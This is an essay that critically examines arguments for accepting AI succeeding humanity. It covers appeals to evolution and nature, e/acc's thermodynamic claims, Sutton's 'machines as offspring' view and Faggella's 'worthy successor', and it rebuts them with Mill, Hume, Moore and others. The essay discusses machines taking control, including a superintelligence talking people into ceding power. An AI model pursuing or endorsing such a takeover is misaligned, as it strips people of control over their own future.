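If the companies and governments that are racing to build AI never manage to restrain one another, machines may end up with most of the power on Earth without anyone having chosen it. Some writers think we should be glad. When they appeal to evolution, their reasoning has three steps:

1. The rise of machines is the next stage of evolution.
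2. People should accept whatever the next stage of evolution is.
3. Therefore people should accept the rise of machines.

Sutton skips the second step when he moves from calling AI inevitable to saying that people should embrace it. His conclusion doesn't follow without that step. People rarely state it openly, and philosophers have criticised versions of it since the eighteenth century.

### Should people follow nature?

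In his essay *On Nature*, published posthumously in 1874, John Stuart Mill asked what people mean when they recommend something as natural. He found that "nature" mainly means either everything that happens, together with its causes, or only what happens without deliberate human action.

In the wide sense of "natural", everything people do is natural. Mill points out that a person who swallows poison obeys the laws of nature as much as a person who eats food. A company that built a superintelligent machine and a government that switched it off would both be following nature, so the advice to follow nature can't help anyone choose between building the machine and switching it off.

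If "natural" means only what happens without deliberate human action, the advice to follow nature rules out far too much. Ploughing a field, wearing clothes and building a bridge all interfere with what would have happened otherwise. Mill also thought the advice was immoral, because hunger, cold and disease kill people after long torments, and anyone who treated others that way would be "the wickedest of men". Machines aren't natural in this sense, because people make them on purpose.

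Neither meaning of "natural" supports the argument that people should accept being succeeded by machines. Machines count as natural only in the wide sense, which also makes it natural for people to resist them.

Mill did think people should study nature. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet should think about the laws of balance, or gravity will pull him into the river. Similarly, evolutionary theory could be very useful to people deciding what to do about AI, including those who want to prevent succession.

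The advocate could try to escape the dilemma by appealing to a long-term trend. He might say that life has produced greater and greater intelligence over billions of years, and that people should go along with this. Gould's drunk man, who drifts away from the wall without any tendency to do so, is a reason to doubt that there is such a trend. Even if there is one, we would need a reason to think it leads somewhere good.

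### From "more evolved" to "better"

David Hume, in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), complained that writers on morality move without warning from saying what is the case to saying what ought to be. He asked them to give a reason for the change. In the argument for succession, the "ought" comes in with the second step, and counterexamples to that step are easy to find. In roughly a billion years, the Sun will be hot enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. This is about as inevitable as anything in science, but its inevitability is no reason to look forward to it.

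If nothing could prevent succession, nobody would have a duty to prevent it, because people can't have a duty to do the impossible. They might also be happier if they accepted it. But inevitability wouldn't make succession good, just as the certainty that every patient will eventually die doesn't make death good or medicine pointless.

In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar complaint about evolution in particular. In "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he criticised Herbert Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", for using "more evolved" as if it meant "higher". Darwin's theory doesn't support this. It explains why some organisms outlast others in particular conditions. If the Earth cooled, the theory could explain equally well why a much simpler species had outlasted us.

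Moore admitted that Spencer mainly held a different view, that pleasure is the only good and evolution is the best guide to getting more of it. That view involves no fallacy, but it makes evolution good only when it produces pleasure, and Spencer would have had to show that evolution reliably does so. Moore also allowed that evolution might have been progress so far. Anyone who thinks so has already decided which results were good, and must still judge each new result separately, because a process can be good on the whole and have some bad results.

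Moore called Spencer's mistake the "naturalistic fallacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he believed that nobody can analyse goodness in non-moral terms, and he found the same fallacy in Jeremy Bentham. Many philosophers reject that broader theory, but they can still accept his criticism of Spencer, because even if "good" meant "pleasant", it wouldn't mean "more evolved".

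Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's friend and defender, accepted in his 1893 Oxford lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that our moral feelings had probably evolved. But he said the same of our immoral feelings, and remarked that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. He thought that moral progress consists in opposing the struggle for existence, in which the strong push the weak aside, and that a decent society tries to make as many people as possible fit to survive.

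The critic Leslie Stephen replied within months, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, that morality might well lose if it had to fight the whole of nature. Huxley partly agreed. In his preface to *Evolution & Ethics and Other Essays* (1894), he wrote that a society that gave up all its inherited aggression would fall to outside enemies, and one with too much would destroy itself. A country that wants to develop AI cautiously while its rivals race ahead has much the same problem.

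Huxley's argument doesn't rule out succession. He wanted society to favour "those who are ethically the best", and an advocate of succession could say that machines might one day be ethically better than people. But the advocate would then have to show that the machines behaved better, and winning the struggle for existence wouldn't be evidence of that.

### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) try to derive the movement's aims from physics. Both names are pseudonyms, and Beff Jezos is the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

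1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turn it into entropy.
2. Living things do this, and intelligent living things and free markets do it better.
3. The universe therefore tends towards larger and smarter civilisations, and to spread to the stars, intelligence will have to move beyond biology.
4. People should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

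The physics comes from Jeremy England, who, according to Inference's *Jeremy England*, led a group at MIT that studied lifelike self-organisation. His theory applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings and also receives useful energy from outside, such as a dish of chemicals under a lamp. It compares the chances that the system will end up in one state, A, or another, B. In simplified form,

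ln[P(A)/P(B)] = −D + R + W − F.

Each letter on the right stands for a difference between A and B.

- D is how much further A is from thermal equilibrium, the state the system would settle into if nothing drove it.
- R is how much more easily A turns back into the starting state.
- W is how much more energy, on average, the system absorbs and gives off as heat on its way to A.
- F is how much more this amount varies between different routes to A.

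The e/acc argument relies on W alone. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* works through the derivation and finds no mistake in it, but objects that the other terms can easily outweigh W. For example, if W is 5, D is 3, R is −4 and F is zero, the total is −2, so A is only about 0.14 times as likely as B, even though A gives off more heat.

Living things also don't clearly give off more heat than lifeless ones. Sunlight that falls on bare soil turns into heat just as sunlight that falls on a tree does. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives roughly the same total amount of sunlight, yet nothing lives there. The theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to supply energy. England's work may help explain how life can arise in particular conditions, but it doesn't show that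 the universe is heading towards intelligent machines.

Even if it did, the fourth step would still need a defence. Jezos and bayeslord first describe the tendency as turning free energy into entropy, and later as turning it into "utility". Forest fires produce entropy quickly, and presumably they don't want more of those. If they want civilisations that do something worthwhile with their energy, they need a view about what is worthwhile, and they can't get one from thermodynamics. A commenter on their post imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

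Jezos and bayeslord also argue for varied and lightly regulated markets by appealing to the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. A version of it follows from the Price equation if the trait *z* is fitness itself. The selection term then becomes Var(*w*)/*w̄*, the variance of fitness divided by its average. If three chatbots leave 1, 2 and 3 descendants, the variance is 2/3 and the average is 2, so selection raises average fitness by 1/3. But if the chatbots that flatter most leave the most descendants, fitness rises because flattery spreads. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect fast adaptation, but not to expect that it will be good for people.

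They also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning intelligence without consciousness, because it would lose to the conscious kind. They offer no evidence for this, and chess programs already beat people without any sign of being conscious. Bostrom feared that competition might instead eliminate consciousness.

### Machines as our children

In his interview with Patel, Sutton also suggested that people could see AI systems as their offspring and celebrate what those systems achieve. He warned against "entitlement", the feeling that things should always go well for humans because they were here first, and recommended taking the point of view of the universe. But the universe has no point of view, so when Sutton says that it is entering a great new stage, he is expressing his own admiration for designed things.

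Hume describes an oak that drops a seed, which grows into a sapling that overtops and destroys the parent tree. He says the relation between the two trees is the same as between a murdered parent and the child who did it, yet nobody blames the sapling. He was arguing that we can't discover right and wrong by reason alone, but his example also fits machines that succeed people. Many readers will object that the sapling didn't intend anything, and Hume's answer, that intention is only the cause of the act, is not very convincing. But if intention makes the moral difference, we can't judge succession by whether the machines descend from us. We would have to know what they intended and whether people had agreed to be succeeded.

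Parents usually hope their children will outlive them, but the parents would die anyway, and their children don't normally cause their deaths. Parents also spend years passing on their values. Patel pointed out that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too, and nobody would happily hand the future to them. He suggested giving AI systems robust values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. Patel replied that people manage to teach children to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without first agreeing on which morality is true.

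Sutton thinks language models are a dead end because they learn from what people have written, and he expects the best future systems to learn from their own experience. If he is right, our successors will learn less from us than today's chatbots do, which also weakens their resemblance to us.

The analogy also leaves out most of the people whom succession would affect. A couple who have a child decide for their own family, but a company that built humanity's successor would be deciding for eight billion people. Sutton wants change to be voluntary, but he points out that most people already have no influence over atom bombs or governments. He is also open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone who thought the tsar was ruling Russia badly before the revolution would still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

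Sutton also says it is rather aggressive to insist that the future go the way one wants. That warning is reasonable, but it also applies to people who build successors against the wishes of others.

### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI analyst and podcaster, wants people to build a "worthy successor", which Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly give it control. His main requirements are that it be conscious and that it be able to keep developing and create new kinds of value. He thinks that human love and happiness are only a small part of what minds could eventually experience, and that we can't imagine the rest, just as a snail can't imagine what people enjoy.

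Whether people should accept being succeeded by machines depends little on whether the machines continue evolution. Suppose the same machines had arrived on a meteorite. They would be neither our offspring nor the next stage of life on Earth, so the arguments from descent and from evolution would fail. But anyone who wanted them to take over because they were conscious and wise would still have that reason. If the machines felt nothing, being descended from us wouldn't give them any well-being for us to care about.

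The argument from the machines' own worth can be put like this.

1. A being matters morally if its life can go well or badly for it, whatever it is made of.
2. Machines could have lives that go very well, and there could be an enormous number of them.
3. A future with more total well-being is better.
4. People should bring about the better future, even if there are no people in it.

The first premise is plausible. If a friend turned out to have a silicon brain but could suffer, it would still be wrong to hurt her. Nobody knows whether the second premise is true, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines.

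The third and fourth premises together have strange implications. Suppose, with invented figures, that the resources which support one person could run 100 machines, each with a tenth of that person's well-being. If the machines are conscious, replacing the person would raise total well-being from 1 to 10. With a probability *p* that they are conscious, the expected total is 10*p*, which is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above 10%. If *p* were 20%, it would follow that we should replace everyone, despite an 80% chance that nobody would be left to benefit.

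A defender could require near-certainty that the machines are conscious before people give up control, and a careful reading of "worthy" might demand this. Even then, the argument assumes that people matter only for their well-being, so beings with more of it may replace them. We don't accept this among humans. A hospital may not kill a gloomy patient to make room for a cheerful one, even if that would raise total well-being.

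Faggella's standard helps with this problem by including willingness, because people who freely gave up control would not be victims in the same way. But if only a majority had to agree, the rest would still lose control against their will. A superintelligent machine might also be able to talk people into almost anything, so their agreement would be better evidence of willingness if they gave it before the machine could influence them.

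Moral standing could also entitle machines to fair treatment without entitling them to rule. Rifat reports that Sutton called it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and suggested that some of them, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. If such systems were conscious, this would be a serious argument against owning them. But citizens share power, so people could keep the vote if machines gained it, as men did when women gained it. The comparison is imperfect because a machine might copy itself a million times before an election, and giving each copy a vote could amount to succession overnight. People would need some other way to share power fairly, and nobody has worked one out yet.

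### Taking our own side

Many people who oppose succession simply want human beings to continue. Defenders of succession reply that this preference needs a justification too. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that it is wrong to count an animal's suffering for less merely because the animal isn't human, and he compares such "speciesism" to racism. If a machine could suffer as we do, it would be hard to see why its suffering should count for less merely because it is a machine. Jezos and bayeslord make a cruder version of this charge, comparing attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

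The comparison with astronomy fails because believing that Earth was at the center of the universe was a mistake about facts, whereas wanting humans to survive isn't a theory about our place in it. Someone can want humans to survive without believing that we are evolution's goal, just as someone can want Welsh to survive without believing that the history of language was leading up to it.

Singer's challenge is harder to answer. The philosopher Bernard Williams took it up in "The Human Prejudice", imagining wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. He thought a person who wanted to help them would have forgotten which side he was on. Williams argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank species, and that people have to start from human concerns. But a racist could also say he was taking his own side, so loyalty can't be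 a complete justification.

The case for refusing succession becomes more persuasive when we consider whom refusal would harm. Unlike racism, which denies rights to people who already exist, a decision not to build humanity's successors would deprive nobody, because the machines would never exist. The people whom succession would displace are alive now and have plans, children and homes. They can object to losing control of their lives without appealing to their species.

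This argument is strongest before anyone builds conscious machines. Conscious machines would have interests of their own, so partiality would justify much less. Parents may feed their own children first, but that doesn't entitle them to starve other people's children. In the same way, people might be justified in keeping control of their governments, but not in tormenting conscious machines or deleting them for convenience.

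A different defence of preserving humanity draws on the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists, even if they could replace it with something slightly better. Few people would let a museum destroy a good old painting to make room for a marginally better new one. The same reasoning could justify preserving humanity even if machines would be an improvement. But it becomes less convincing as the improvement gets larger, and Faggella has a very large improvement in mind.

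Jezos and bayeslord also reply that if every species in our ancestry had feared its successors, we would never have existed. That is a reason for us to be glad that our ancestors didn't prevent us, but it doesn't show that they would have been wrong to try. New species also often branch off without replacing the old one, so people could welcome new kinds of mind and still refuse to make way for them.

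### The argument that machines are unnatural

Some opponents of AI argue that it would be wrong to let machines replace living things because machines are artificial. This appeal to nature fails for the same reason as the argument that succession is good because it is natural.

A computer is as natural as a tree in Mill's wide sense of the word, because both work entirely by the laws of physics and chemistry. It is unnatural in his narrow sense, but so are spectacles, vaccines and cooked food. Mill wrote that being unnatural is no reason to blame something, and that the worst crimes are no more unnatural to human beings than most of the virtues. Moore likewise called it a fallacy to argue that a thing is bad because it is unnatural.

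Hume also considered "unnatural" in the sense of unusual. A superintelligent machine would be unusual, at least at first. But Hume observed that heroic virtue is as unusual as the most brutal barbarity. He concluded that the difference between natural and unnatural, in any sense of those words, can't mark the difference between virtue and vice.

A long evolutionary history alone does not earn a species its place, though opponents of succession sometimes also argue that it does for humans. Tapeworms and the malaria parasite have ancestries as long as ours, and doctors still try to get rid of them.
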